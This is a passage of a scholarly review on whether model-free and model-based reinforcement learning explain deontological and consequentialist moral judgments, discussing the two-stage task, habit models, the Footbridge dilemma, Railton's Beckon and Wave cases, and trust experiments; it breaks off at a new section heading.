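Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019) write in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* that the two-stage task is widely considered a gold standard for measuring model-free and model-based control. But someone who plans with a mistaken understanding of the task can look partly model-free.

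Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across this problem while studying habits. In a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that their participants' choices fitted neither strategy and that they concluded people had misunderstood the instructions. They rewrote the task as a story that explained why the unusual transitions happened. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported early results from 45 people, who played versions about magic carpets or spaceships. The median weight on planning was 0.76 for the carpets and 0.79 for the spaceships, about double the original 0.39. In the full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) concluded that people with detailed instructions show little or no simple model-free influence.

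They also simulated players that only planned, and gave some of them a false belief. One kind of player assumed that a particular first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. The standard analysis classified these players as a mixture of model-based and model-free. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that fairly small changes to the design can cause the opposite mistake, making a purely model-free player look model-based.

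The claim that people are almost pure planners has not held up so well. When other researchers gave 59 students the carpet story, they again found a mixture of planning and model-free control, even after excluding everyone who failed a question about the rules. People may also have had little reason to plan in the original version, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out that planning did not earn them more. People also can't plan without a model of the task. In an experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people did not know which feature of a shape determined what would come next, and as a group they showed model-free influence but no detectable planning.

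So a score on this task partly measures a person's understanding of the task. It may also be a poor measure of habit, because Claire Gillan and colleagues found in 2015 that people's model-free scores were unrelated to how habitually they behaved in a devaluation test. The equations can still describe two ways of choosing, but it is risky to treat a person's score as the strength of a separate brain system.

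### Habits that store no value

A more recent challenge concerns the cached value itself. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people. In the main task, participants saw pictures one at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. Some rounds had only two pictures, which were easy to keep in mind, and others had up to six.

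Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learns values from prediction errors should gradually come to avoid the wrong key she has pressed more often, because it has been wrong more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they no longer did so in four of the five datasets that tested that many. In two datasets, late errors even tended to be ones that people had already made more often.

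Collins explains this with two processes. One is working memory, which learns from a single result but holds little and soon forgets. The other is a slow habit that strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture, roughly like this:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

The formula contains no reward, so if the boy shoves and gets punished, the strength of the habit still rises from 0 to 0.2, even though the value of shoving falls from 0 to −2. Habit alone could never teach a person which key is right. But if the person uses working memory to pick the right key often enough, the habit of pressing it will strengthen, and the person will seem to have learned its value.

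Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a similar process in mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, they trained mice to go left or right depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved, and rose less as the movement became a predictable response to the sound. It did not change significantly when a reward was bigger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine release there during a movement, the mice became more likely to repeat that movement. Dopamine in the ventral striatum still signaled reward prediction error, so the mice seem to have both signals.

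Dopamine can also track errors unrelated to reward or movement. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that striatal dopamine reflected the size of rats' errors in predicting neutral cues. This is closer to the infants learning which syllables go together than to the boy learning not to shove. A dopamine prediction error therefore doesn't by itself show that an animal is learning what is good or bad.

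Other work questions the gradual updating in the formula. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that, in a task where people chose repeatedly among four options, learning was best described by a rule in which the latest reward replaces the chosen option's value. This amounts to a learning rate of 1. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) questions the wider assumption that a few gradually updated values summarize past rewards and drive choice.

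Collins does not rule out value learning. A model that combined working memory, habit and value learning fitted her data less well but could still reproduce the pattern of errors, and she acknowledges that value learning may matter more in other tasks.

Collins's results matter for moral intuition because a habit that stores no value doesn't represent any act as good or bad. A man who has kept his promises for forty years might keep the next one out of habit, but the strength of that habit would not make breaking it seem wrong to him. To explain why it would seem wrong, a theory needs a stored record of how bad an act was, a Pavlovian response to signs of harm, or a quick prediction of the result. Her experiments are a weak test of the first possibility, because the worst thing that happened to most participants was a message that they had pressed the wrong key. In the one dataset where people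 could lose points, they behaved no differently, but losing a point is much less serious than making a friend cry.

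## Do these systems explain deontological and consequentialist judgments?

Someone who both plans and relies on cached values will sometimes get two different answers. The footbridge dilemma looks like such a case. Pushing people has nearly always turned out badly, but this push would kill one person and save five. In 2013, Cushman and Crockett each proposed that moral dilemmas are difficult because of such conflicts.

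### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

Cushman wanted to replace the contrast between emotion and reason because he thought that either answer to Footbridge requires both. Someone who wants to push the man has to care whether the five workers live, not just calculate that five is more than one. Someone who refuses has to understand what the push involves and what purpose the man's death would serve. Cushman proposed instead that consequentialist judgments come from the value people attach to an expected outcome, such as a broken nose, and deontological judgments come from the value they attach to the act itself, such as hitting.

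He then linked outcome values to model-based control and act values to model-free control. A person who works out the consequences will find the same trade-off in Switch and Footbridge, and will favour acting in both if she cares about each life equally. But her cached values for the two acts differ. As a child, she probably pushed other children on a playground, and she has probably seen people push each other in films. The pushing usually ended in pain or punishment. Pulling levers has no such history, so she feels torn in Footbridge but much less in Switch.

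Ayars (2016) points out in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that people also object to poisoning one person's drink to save five others, even though this doesn't look violent and putting something in a drink has rarely led to trouble. Cushman can explain this because he thinks people also learn values for acts under abstract descriptions, such as "harm a person". He uses the same idea to explain why harm as a means seems worse than harm as a side effect. In Footbridge, harming the man is a subgoal, a step in the plan to save the five. In Switch, the subgoal is only to divert a trolley. People have learned that setting out to harm someone tends to end badly, but not that diverting things does.

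People also tend to think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Cushman suggests that people store values mainly for things they might do, and much less for doing nothing, which is always an option. The thought of poisoning someone therefore triggers an immediate aversion, but people have to think through the consequences of withholding the antidote to see how bad it is.

Cushman doesn't claim that people learn all their aversions to acts this way. He thinks the aversion to incest depends at least partly on an evolved mechanism for recognizing close relatives, so his theory of learning does little to explain why people condemn Julie and Mark.

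### What the Pavlovian system adds

Crockett also attributes consequentialist judgments largely to planning, but thinks deontological judgments come from several systems interacting. Crockett compares the model-based, model-free and Pavlovian systems to three experts who each vote for an action. Their values for each action add up, and the softmax function turns the total into the probability of choosing that action.

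For example, suppose planning gives pushing the man a value of +4, the cached value is −3, and the Pavlovian response to the thought of screams and gore contributes −2. The total is −1. If doing nothing is worth 0 and β is 1, the chance of approving the push is 27%. If a lever opens a trapdoor under the man instead, planning still contributes +4, but the lever has a cached value of 0 and the less gruesome picture contributes only −1. The total is +3, and the chance of approval rises to 95%. These numbers are invented, but people do approve of the trapdoor more often than the push, even though the man dies to stop the trolley in both cases.

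The Pavlovian reluctance to act could also help explain why people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, since letting someone die doesn't require overcoming that reluctance.

Crockett's explanation of harm as a means relies on pruning, the tendency to stop following a branch of a decision tree at the first bad outcome. People judge the trapdoor case worse than one in which the lever sends the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing, even though both involve a lever and one death. If each life counts for 1, pulling the lever is worth 5 − 1 = 4 in both cases. Suppose pruning halves the weight of the first bad outcome on a branch and of everything after it. In the side-track case, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches, so only the death loses weight, and pulling the lever is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue depends on the death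 and comes after it on the same branch, so both lose half their weight, and pulling the lever is worth 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Planning still favours pulling the lever, but a weaker aversion is now enough to outweigh it.

Cushman and Crockett therefore disagree about where the objection to using people comes from. Cushman holds that people learn it from the consequences of intentional harm, while Crockett holds that it can come from the position of the harm in the plan, even if people have learned nothing special about intentional harm. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using plans without a victim. If Crockett is right, people should undervalue a plan that requires them to endure pain to get a benefit, compared with a plan in which the same pain is a by-product.

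Both explanations fit the answers to Loop, in which the worker's body stops the trolley but nobody pushes him. In the survey of 42 countries, people accepted the sacrifice somewhat less often in Loop than in Switch, but much more often than in Footbridge. Using someone as a means seems to matter, but most of the gap between Switch and Footbridge must come from something else, such as the push.

Crockett also cites evidence from the brain. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which seems to combine cached values with the results of planning, makes people less likely to give deontological answers to cases like Footbridge. Stress, which shifts people from planning towards cached values, makes such answers more likely. So does a drug that enhances serotonin, which researchers have linked to Pavlovian predictions of harm. But a theory that contrasts emotion with reason could explain much of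 this too. The drug also increased condemnation only in people already high in empathy, so it may have made them more upset about the victim instead of more reluctant to act.

### Pretending to kill someone

In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested whether acts themselves are aversive, apart from any harm to a victim, by asking people to perform acts that looked violent but hurt nobody. They divided 108 people into three groups. One group hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he had a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica handgun in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Before each act, the experimenter told them that it was pretend and would cause no harm. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar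 movements with no violent meaning, such as slicing a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

Cushman and colleagues measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow, often under stress. While people waited for the acts, it rose by an average of 75 units in those who would perform the violent acts, 34 in those who would watch them, and 29 in those who would make the harmless movements. A similar gap appeared even before the first act. Performers and watchers both knew that nobody would get hurt, and could imagine an injury equally well. The researchers therefore concluded that people are averse to performing violent acts as well as to the harm that usually follows.

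This is fairly good evidence that an aversion can persist when people know nobody is in danger, but weaker evidence that the aversion is to the act alone. Performers' and watchers' blood vessels responded differently, but both groups reported similar levels of negative feeling afterwards. The researchers also left 33 people out of the physiological analysis because of faulty equipment, mistakes and implausible readings. And pretending to shoot a stranger in the face may be more embarrassing than cutting up a cardboard loaf, which the harmless movements did not control for.

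People with stronger physical reactions were less willing to sacrifice one person to save many when they later answered five dilemmas. The correlation was −0.32 among 71 people, so the reactions account for about a tenth of the variation in answers. A separate study in the same paper makes it harder to attribute this correlation to a learned aversion to harm. In that study, people counted backwards in sevens and then rated how acceptable it would be to throw someone off a sinking lifeboat to save everyone else. Their physical reactions to the arithmetic predicted their ratings about equally well (−0.31 among 51 people), though not their yes-or-no answers. Because the arithmetic involved no harm, both correlations may reflect a general tendency to react strongly to stress.

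### Upset by the act or by the injury

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, used questionnaires to compare the two sources of aversion more directly. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much each item on a list would upset them. Nine items described acts that look violent but cause no harm, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife whose blade retracts. Fourteen described suffering that the person would only witness, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Eleven described ordinary annoyances, such as losing electrical power for a day, so the researchers could correct for people who find everything upsetting. In the first experiment, participants then judged six dilemmas in which someone else could harm one person to save several.

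Across four experiments, aversion to the acts predicted condemnation better than aversion to the suffering did. The link held even when people answered the two sets of questions two years apart. In a fifth experiment, Miller and colleagues varied how aversive an action was and how much suffering it would cause, and found that each had a large, independent effect on moral judgment. So the results don't support a theory in which only acts matter.

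The first four experiments are limited because they only measured correlations. Ayars suggests that people with strict rules against killing might both condemn the sacrifices and dislike imitating a murder, without the dislike causing the condemnation. The fifth experiment partly addresses this problem because it varied the actions.

*Not Just Bad Actions* (Reynolds and Conway, 2018) argues that concern about bad outcomes also contributes to condemnation in dilemmas. A simple correlation could easily hide this. Someone who hates to see people suffer has a reason to spare the man on the footbridge and a reason to save the five workers. If the two reasons roughly cancel out, her concern will seem to have no effect on her answer, even though it affected her thinking on both sides.

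### When an aversion is not a moral judgment

Ayars's first objection is that people learn many aversions that they don't treat as moral. She imagines that Sam goes to his favourite coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. The prediction error is enormous, and Sam may never want to enter a coffee shop again, but he doesn't think it's wrong for other people to drink coffee there. Similarly, the participants who smacked a doll against a table presumably didn't think they were doing wrong, although their blood vessels narrowed.

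Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people's aversion to doing harm themselves underlies their condemnation of harm by others. They propose that people judge an act by imagining how it would feel to do it, a process they call "evaluative simulation". Hannikainen, Miller and Cushman, in *Act versus Impact*, asked 612 visitors to a website whether they judge others by imagining themselves doing the same thing or by taking the position of the people affected. Of the 607 people included in one comparison, 234 said they imagined doing the act and 373 said they took the position of those affected. People who said that morality depends on how an act feels also gave more weight to imagining themselves doing it, but the correlation was only 0.24. These are self-reports, and people may not notice a quick simulation when it happens.

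However, evaluative simulation doesn't solve the coffee shop problem, because Sam can easily imagine how awful he would feel in the queue and he still wouldn't condemn the customers. Someone relying on cached values alone could not distinguish Sam's aversion from the aversion to pushing, because a cached value contains no information about why an act turned out badly. This is a problem for the reply a defender of Cushman might make, that Sam's aversion comes from danger to himself while the aversion to pushing comes from other people's pain and from punishment.

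A better reply is that aversion is only part of the explanation. Ayars suggests a hybrid theory in which people condemn the push both because they recognize that it breaks a rule against intentionally harming others and because they feel an aversion to pushing. This fits a 2009 finding by Greene, Cushman and others that using physical force makes a sacrifice seem worse only when the harm is intentional. It also explains why Sam's fear doesn't turn into disapproval, since drinking coffee breaks no rule. But on this theory, cached values no longer fully explain deontological judgments. Cushman's theory was attractive partly because it explained these judgments without assuming that people know complicated moral rules, and a defender of the hybrid theory has to explain where those rules come from.

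This objection holds against any claim, whether Cushman's or Crockett's, that a learned aversion is enough to produce a judgment that something is wrong. It does not refute the more modest claim that aversion makes some rule-breaking seem worse.

### Different childhoods

If people learn to condemn the push from their experience of pushing, people with different experiences should judge it differently. Ayars sees little sign of this, citing research in which about 90% of people called the push impermissible and another study in which children as young as three condemned it. Boys across many cultures are more physically aggressive than girls and see more violence on screens, so she thinks men might have learned a stronger aversion to violence. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to accept such sacrifices.

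The comparison between men and women is weaker than it looks, because a cached value depends on how badly an act usually turns out, and more experience soon makes little difference. For the boy who shoved his playmates, ten punishments had brought the cached value close to its limit, and ninety more would barely lower it. A girl who shoved people ten times, with the same results, would develop almost the same aversion. Boys might even learn a weaker aversion if adults punished a smaller share of their shoves. Ayars considers the possibility that a small amount of experience is enough for nearly everyone, though she wants evidence for it.

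Her claim that people agree so widely has also lost some support since 2016, because answers to Footbridge in the survey of 42 countries were almost evenly split and varied by country. Experience could explain this variation, but the survey doesn't show that it does, because countries also differ in many other ways.

Cushman's theory also predicts that typical ways of harming people seem worse than unusual ones. In the 2009 study, people objected just as much to pushing the man with a long pole as with bare hands. Cushman could reply that pushing with a pole is still pushing. That may be right, but if he can always choose a description under which an act has a history of bad outcomes, the prediction becomes very hard to test.

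Miller and colleagues describe a then unpublished experiment in which people pretended to harm someone in typical or unusual ways, for example by pulling a trigger directly or with a string. Blood pressure rose more when people thought about the typical versions, although the imagined harm was the same. This is some evidence for his prediction about aversion, but the experiment measured blood pressure, not moral judgment.

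Ayars is right that Cushman's evidence doesn't show that experience affects people's judgments, though she hasn't ruled out an effect. None of these studies compares people whose pushes had measurably different results. Experimenters could address this by controlling what people experience and then testing their judgments.

### Harm as a goal and harm as a side effect

Ayars's remaining objection is that Cushman makes the wrong comparison when he explains the role of intention. Cushman compares the goal of harming a person with the goal of diverting a trolley, and the first plausibly has a worse history. But everyone who reads Switch knows that diverting the trolley will kill a man, so the relevant question is whether harming someone on purpose has a worse history than harming someone as a foreseen side effect.

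Cushman could say that people attach cached values only to what they aim at, not to side effects. However, Miller and colleagues themselves suggest that people can learn an aversion to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. They found that people who disliked pretend violence were slightly more likely to object to killing as a side effect, though the result was only marginal. In experiments from 2015, Cushman and Morris found that people can attach cached values to goals, such as reaching a blue screen, and not just to particular choices. But the participants both aimed at the blue screen and foresaw it, so this doesn't show that people leave out side effects.

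Alternatively, intentional harm might usually turn out worse for the person who does it. Ayars doubts this too. A girl who grabs a toy from a crowded shelf, knowing that she will knock the others to the floor, will probably get a scolding even though breaking them wasn't her goal. Adults seldom accept the excuse that foreseen harm was an unavoidable part of doing something much better. There is some evidence that pain hurts more when the victim thinks it was intentional, but that research compared intentional harm with accidents, not with foreseen side effects.

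The best reply is to replace Cushman's explanation of intention with Crockett's. Ayars acknowledges that her objection applies less to Crockett, since pruning depends on where the harm comes in a plan and doesn't require people to have had worse experiences with intentional harm. The objection therefore stands against Cushman's version but not against every theory that uses these systems. Crockett's version still needs its own evidence, because the evidence for pruning comes from a task in which people planned for rewards and no lives were at stake.

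## Is the refusal to push in Footbridge a habit or a judgment of character?

Railton finds Cushman's explanation of Footbridge promising, but thinks it makes it puzzling that the intuition against pushing has lasted. Cached values change slowly, but they do change. A man whose cellar light has burned out may still flip the switch out of habit, even when he is on his way down to replace the bulb, but he will stop if the light stays broken for several weeks. Philosophers and psychologists have been thinking about Footbridge for decades, yet to most of them pushing the man still seems much worse than pulling the lever in Switch.

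A defender of cached values has a fairly good answer. The man in the cellar gets a prediction error each time he flips the switch and stays in the dark. A philosopher who thinks about Footbridge doesn't push anybody, so she gets no such errors from acting. She might learn something from imagining a push that saves five people, but the shoves she sees in real life still end badly.

A persistent feeling also wouldn't show that people are using a model of the situation instead of a stored value. Greene points out that unconscious models can be as hard to change as habits. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong. So the puzzle helps little in deciding between the two explanations, and Railton's new cases are more useful.

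### Bus, Beckon and Wave

If people refuse to push because of a stored aversion to violent shoving, they should reject sacrifices that need a shove and accept those that don't. Railton looked for cases where people accept a sacrifice that needs a shove, and for cases where they reject one that doesn't.

In Bus, you are in a city where suicide bombers have been attacking crowded buses. You and a large man are getting off a bus when you see a bomber running towards the closing doors. If you push the man into the bomber, the bomb will kill them both on the pavement. If you just get off, the bomb will kill the bomber and five passengers inside. You will be unhurt either way. Should you push the man?

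In Beckon, a trolley is about to kill five workers. A large man is standing on the far side of the track, where he can't see the trolley coming. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track and die, and his body will stop the trolley. Should you beckon?

In Wave, you can save the five workers by waving them off the track. But another worker, standing beside the track, will see you wave, step in front of the trolley and die. Should you wave?

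Railton put these cases to students in his introductory ethics classes, who answered anonymously on handheld devices. He also asked whether they would trust a roommate or friend more, less or the same after learning that this person had done the act, and which of the potential victims had seemed closest when they pictured the scene. The most recent results he gives are:

| Case | Would do it | Would trust the person more | Would trust the person less | Single victim seemed closest |
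|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% | 28% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% | 58% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% | 65% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% | 17% |

Beckon and Wave involve almost the same gesture and no force, yet 58% of the students would not beckon and 87% would wave. Using the man's body to stop the trolley can't fully explain the difference either, because 90% would pull the lever in Loop, which also uses a man's body to stop the trolley.

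Railton proposes that people intuitively model what kind of person could do each act. He speculates that when students imagine pushing the man, they quickly consider how it would feel, how it would look to others, and how they would explain it afterwards. Most of them feel strong resistance. Someone who could push without that resistance is probably more callous than most people, and so less trustworthy. Pulling a lever reveals much less about character, because a person with ordinary feelings could bring herself to do it in an emergency. Railton observes that you can imagine bystanders at Switch shouting at you to throw the switch, but can hardly imagine bystanders at Footbridge shouting at you to push the man.

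He thinks Beckon requires a similar coldness, since you have to use the man's trust to kill him. In Wave, you rely on the five workers, not the man who dies, to follow your gesture. Bus is different because everyone in the city faces the same threat, so the push can seem like a desperate act of group self-defence. It was also the only case where most students (53%) felt closest to the five people they could save.

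A simpler explanation is that students distrust anyone who does what they think is wrong. Railton replies that 41% of the class had said they should push in Footbridge, yet nobody would trust a friend more for doing it and only 21% would trust the friend as much as before. This is a good reply, but it also raises a problem for him. If the same students answered both questions, at least a fifth of the class favoured pushing and would still trust a pusher less, so their judgment of the pusher's character didn't settle their view of the push.

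### Other explanations of the polls

Railton describes his method as "far from any approved experimental protocol". Only about 30 to 45 students answered each question, and about a quarter of the class were women. The students saw the results of earlier polls, and answering several questions in one session may have encouraged them to be consistent. The 58% who refused to beckon were 22 of 38 students, so a larger group might well split evenly. But the gap between Beckon (16 students in favour) and Wave (33 in favour) is too big to be due to chance.

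He also concedes that Bus differs from Footbridge in far too many ways to be a minimal test. Greene replies that the push in Bus may still trigger an aversion, which the context then defuses or makes easy to override. He says he would feel better about letting the man fall into the bomber, or about knocking both of them off the bus as a side effect of pulling a lever, than about pushing the man. This is only one person's introspection, but it shows that someone can approve of pushing the man and still feel averse to doing it.

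Cushman could also say that the push in Bus has a different history, since people have seen many films in which somebody saves others by tackling an attacker. For Beckon, he could say people have learned that luring someone into danger ends badly. Wave doesn't rule this out, because a person who waves to warn five workers isn't luring anyone, even if her hand moves the same way. But this has the same weakness as his reply about the long pole, since he would be choosing the description to suit the result.

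### Who trusts a person who would push?

In one experiment from *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016), 144 people played a trust game for real money. Each player could send some of her money to a partner, knowing that the experimenters would multiply it and that the partner could return any amount. Before deciding, she learned whether her partner had endorsed the push in Footbridge. Players sent an average of 59% of their money to partners who had rejected the push and 40% to partners who had endorsed it.

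Players still sent more to partners who rejected the sacrifice (67% against 56%) when the large man fell through a trapdoor, so the distrust did not depend on the pushing. In Switch, the difference in trust largely disappeared. In an experiment with 740 people, 70% of those who read Footbridge preferred a partner who rejected the sacrifice, while 64% of those who read Switch preferred one who accepted it. Everett and colleagues suggest that people distrust those who are willing to use others as a mere means. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a conversation with Crockett, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman offers another possible reason, which is that a person who decides by consequences might break a rule with you if the circumstances seemed to call for it.

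In another of these experiments, which comes closer to Railton's idea, some partners who endorsed pushing said the decision had been very difficult, and others said it had been very easy. Players rated those who reported difficulty as more moral. This fits Railton's explanation, since someone who finds the choice hard probably has ordinary feelings about killing. But the reported difficulty did not significantly affect how much money players sent.

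The basic result held up in a 2017 replication, which FORRT's online record of replications lists under *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*. However, *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* reports that people associate deontological judgments with warmth and consequentialist ones with competence, so their impression of someone who makes consequentialist judgments is not entirely negative.

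It is less clear that people trust those who reject the sacrifice because of what the judgment reveals about their character. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that people mostly trust those who agree with them. In its dilemma, a doctor at a military hospital can divert leaking gas from a group of patients towards a single soldier. The researchers varied the details, and 930 people each played eight trust games with partners who had judged some version of the dilemma. People who favoured diverting the gas trusted partners who agreed with them about 1.2 points more, on a five-point scale, than partners who disagreed. People who opposed it also trusted partners who agreed with them more, by about 0.8 points.

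In some versions, the doctor sounds an alarm that leads the soldier to switch on the ventilation himself, unaware that this will bring the gas into his own room. This is quite like Beckon, where the victim also walks into danger in response to a signal. Yet having the soldier trigger his own death had no detectable effect on trust. Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may understate such effects, because it controlled for each person's own answer, and a dilemma's details may affect trust by changing that answer.

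Most people in this study favoured diverting the gas, which left open whether the pattern extends to cases like Footbridge. The researchers went back to a pilot study with 272 people and found the same pattern in Footbridge, where people who would push trusted others who would push. Everett and colleagues had found that players who endorsed pushing mostly had no preference between partners, but in their experiment with real money only about 40 players endorsed it, too few to rule out a moderate preference.

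So people may first decide that pushing is wrong and then distrust anyone who disagrees, which is the reverse of Railton's order. This doesn't easily explain his students' answers, because many who favoured pushing would still trust a pusher less. One possible reason is that he asked about a friend who had actually killed someone. The players in the experiments knew only what their partners had said about a hypothetical case, and someone can easily say they would push without being very cold.

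### Are people who would push really more callous?

Railton thinks the inference about character is accurate. He cites a 2015 study in which the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people more disposed to push scored higher on psychopathy and lower on altruism. Everett and colleagues add that people who endorse such sacrifices also seem less averse to harming others in everyday situations, where no greater good is at stake.

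These are differences between groups, and they don't mean that a typical person who would push is callous. Around half of the visitors to Awad and colleagues' website accepted the push, and few of them can have been psychopaths. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* also reports that people who rejected the trapdoor sacrifice were expected to be more trustworthy in a trust game, but were not. Accepting a trapdoor may reveal less about character than accepting a push, so this result doesn't contradict the 2015 study, but it suggests that people read too much into a single answer.

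An inaccurate inference could still explain why people refuse to push. It would just make the refusal a poorer guide to anyone's character.

### Personal force around the world

Physical force makes a difference, though Beckon shows that people can object without it. In 2022, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues followed up the 2009 finding by Greene and others that using force makes a sacrifice seem worse when the harm is intentional, in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, people in all 45 countries their study covered accepted the sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Footbridge.

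Bago and colleagues found an effect of personal force in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. In Western countries, they also confirmed that the effect depends on intention. Elsewhere the evidence for this was inconclusive, and the result depended on the rules for excluding participants.

Both explanations can account for the effect of force. People everywhere could learn an aversion to shoving, or they could notice that it may take a colder person to kill with her own hands than with a lever. The role of intention fits Railton's explanation a little better, since people can infer little about someone's character from an accidental shove, but Cushman can explain it if people store values for intentional harm. Researchers don't know exactly what force changes. According to *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, force might strengthen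 the reluctance to harm, weaken the inclination to save the larger group, or both.

### How to separate the two explanations

One approach is to keep the act the same and change what it reveals about the person. Suppose Maria pushes the man off the footbridge. In one version, she has spent twenty years caring for sick children, she sobs as she pushes, and she would have jumped herself if her weight could have stopped the trolley. In the other, she shows no distress and goes to lunch afterward. If people object to the push because of what it reveals about her, it should seem much less wrong in the first version. If they object because of a stored value for pushing, they should think better of Maria in the first version but still find the push about equally wrong. The experiment on difficult decisions was similar, but it measured what people thought of the partner, not whether their view of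 the push changed.

Railton removed the person by asking his students about self-driving cars, which have no character to judge, and their answers shifted within days. But the cars also don't push anyone, so the shift fits either explanation.

The opposite approach is to test an act that has usually caused harm but reveals nothing about the character of the person doing it. Participants could play a game in which pressing a blue button usually hurts another player and pressing a red one usually doesn't. The experimenter would then announce that the buttons had swapped effects and check that everyone understood. If participants were still reluctant to press the blue button, or thought it worse for someone else to press it than the red one, a judgment of character could hardly explain why.

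## What happens when people learn moral choices in the laboratory?

Experimenters have already built a game much like the one with the two buttons. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, had people choose repeatedly between two symbols. One symbol usually brought the participant more money and gave someone else a painful shock on the hand. The other usually brought less money and a shock too weak to hurt. Participants had to find out which was which by trying them, and after each choice they watched a video of the other person's face. (The other person was working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos in advance.)

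Of the 79 people who played online, 29 came to favour the symbol that spared the other person, 24 came to favour the money, and 26 showed no clear preference. People facing the same odds learned to choose differently, depending on which result mattered more to them.

In some blocks, the researchers ran a devaluation test. After ten rounds, they announced that there would be no more shocks, or no more money, and looked at the next choice, before the participant had seen any new results. People who had been sparing the other person changed their choices at once when the shocks stopped, but not when the money stopped. Those who had favoured the money did the opposite. Someone who had stored a single value for each symbol would have kept choosing as before.

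Participants must therefore have kept separate expectations about money and pain. They could have done this without planning, by storing two cached values for each symbol. But the result counts against the idea that hurting someone just leaves one bad feeling attached to the act, at least after ten rounds.

The switch may have been incomplete because people had learned less about the result they cared less about. Someone who had barely noticed which symbol paid better would not know which one to choose once the shocks stopped. The incomplete switch is therefore not clear evidence of a lingering reluctance to choose the symbol that used to bring shocks.

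### Shocks for a stranger

In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge, Crockett and colleagues (2020) tested whether people learn differently when someone else could be hurt. They adapted the two-step task so that players tried to avoid electric shocks instead of winning money. Participants played half of the 272 rounds for themselves and half for a stranger, of whom they had seen only a gloved hand waving from the other side of a door. Nobody received shocks during the game, but the researchers told participants that each person would afterwards receive a tenth of the shocks accumulated in the rounds played for them.

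In each round, the participant chose between two images. That choice led by a usual or an unusual route to a second choice, after which the participant saw a symbol for a shock or no shock. A model-free learner would tend to switch images after any shock, while a model-based learner would take the route into account.

The 36 people in the analysis did some of both. They were more likely to switch images after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to themselves, whether or not the route was the usual one. After rounds without a shock, it made no clear difference who was at risk. It is therefore unlikely that people were just paying less attention to the stranger.

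Lockwood and colleagues then compared several mathematical models of the choices. The best model used different learning rates for outcomes with and without a shock, and included a tendency to repeat earlier choices. It also gave planning a separate weight for each recipient, averaging 0.55 when people played for themselves and 0.45 when they played for the stranger.

These weights are relative, so the weight on planning can fall even if people plan just as much. In a separate analysis, signs of model-based control were about as strong for the stranger as for the self, while signs of model-free control were stronger for the stranger. People apparently planned just as much when someone else might get hurt, but added some model-free caution.

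The difference is modest and comes from a small sample. Feher da Silva and Hare's criticism of the two-step task applies here too, since a player who misunderstands the rules can look model-free. But the same people played for both recipients under the same rules, and the model fitted both sets of choices about equally well. Confusion could explain the difference only if people became confused in a particular way when they played for the stranger. The extra caution also had no downside in this game, because simulated players who only planned received about as many shocks as those who never planned.

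Participants had also answered questions about morality in the weeks before the experiment. The more strongly they rejected harming an innocent person to help several others, the more model-free their choices tended to be when they played for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37). Cushman's and Crockett's theories both suggest such a link.

Another result fits Cushman's theory less well. Participants rated the wrongness of 23 harmful acts, which varied in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would be to perform. If model-free learning produces an aversion to acts themselves, participants who relied more on it should have given more weight to how unpleasant the act was. But several signs of model-free learning were associated with giving more weight to the victim's suffering, and none was clearly associated with giving weight to the act's unpleasantness. Lockwood and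 colleagues point out that being model-free in their task meant reacting immediately to a bad outcome. That explanation is sensible, but it also makes a model-free score in this task a poor measure of the stored aversion Cushman has in mind. The researchers describe all these links with moral judgment as exploratory.

### Winning rewards for someone else

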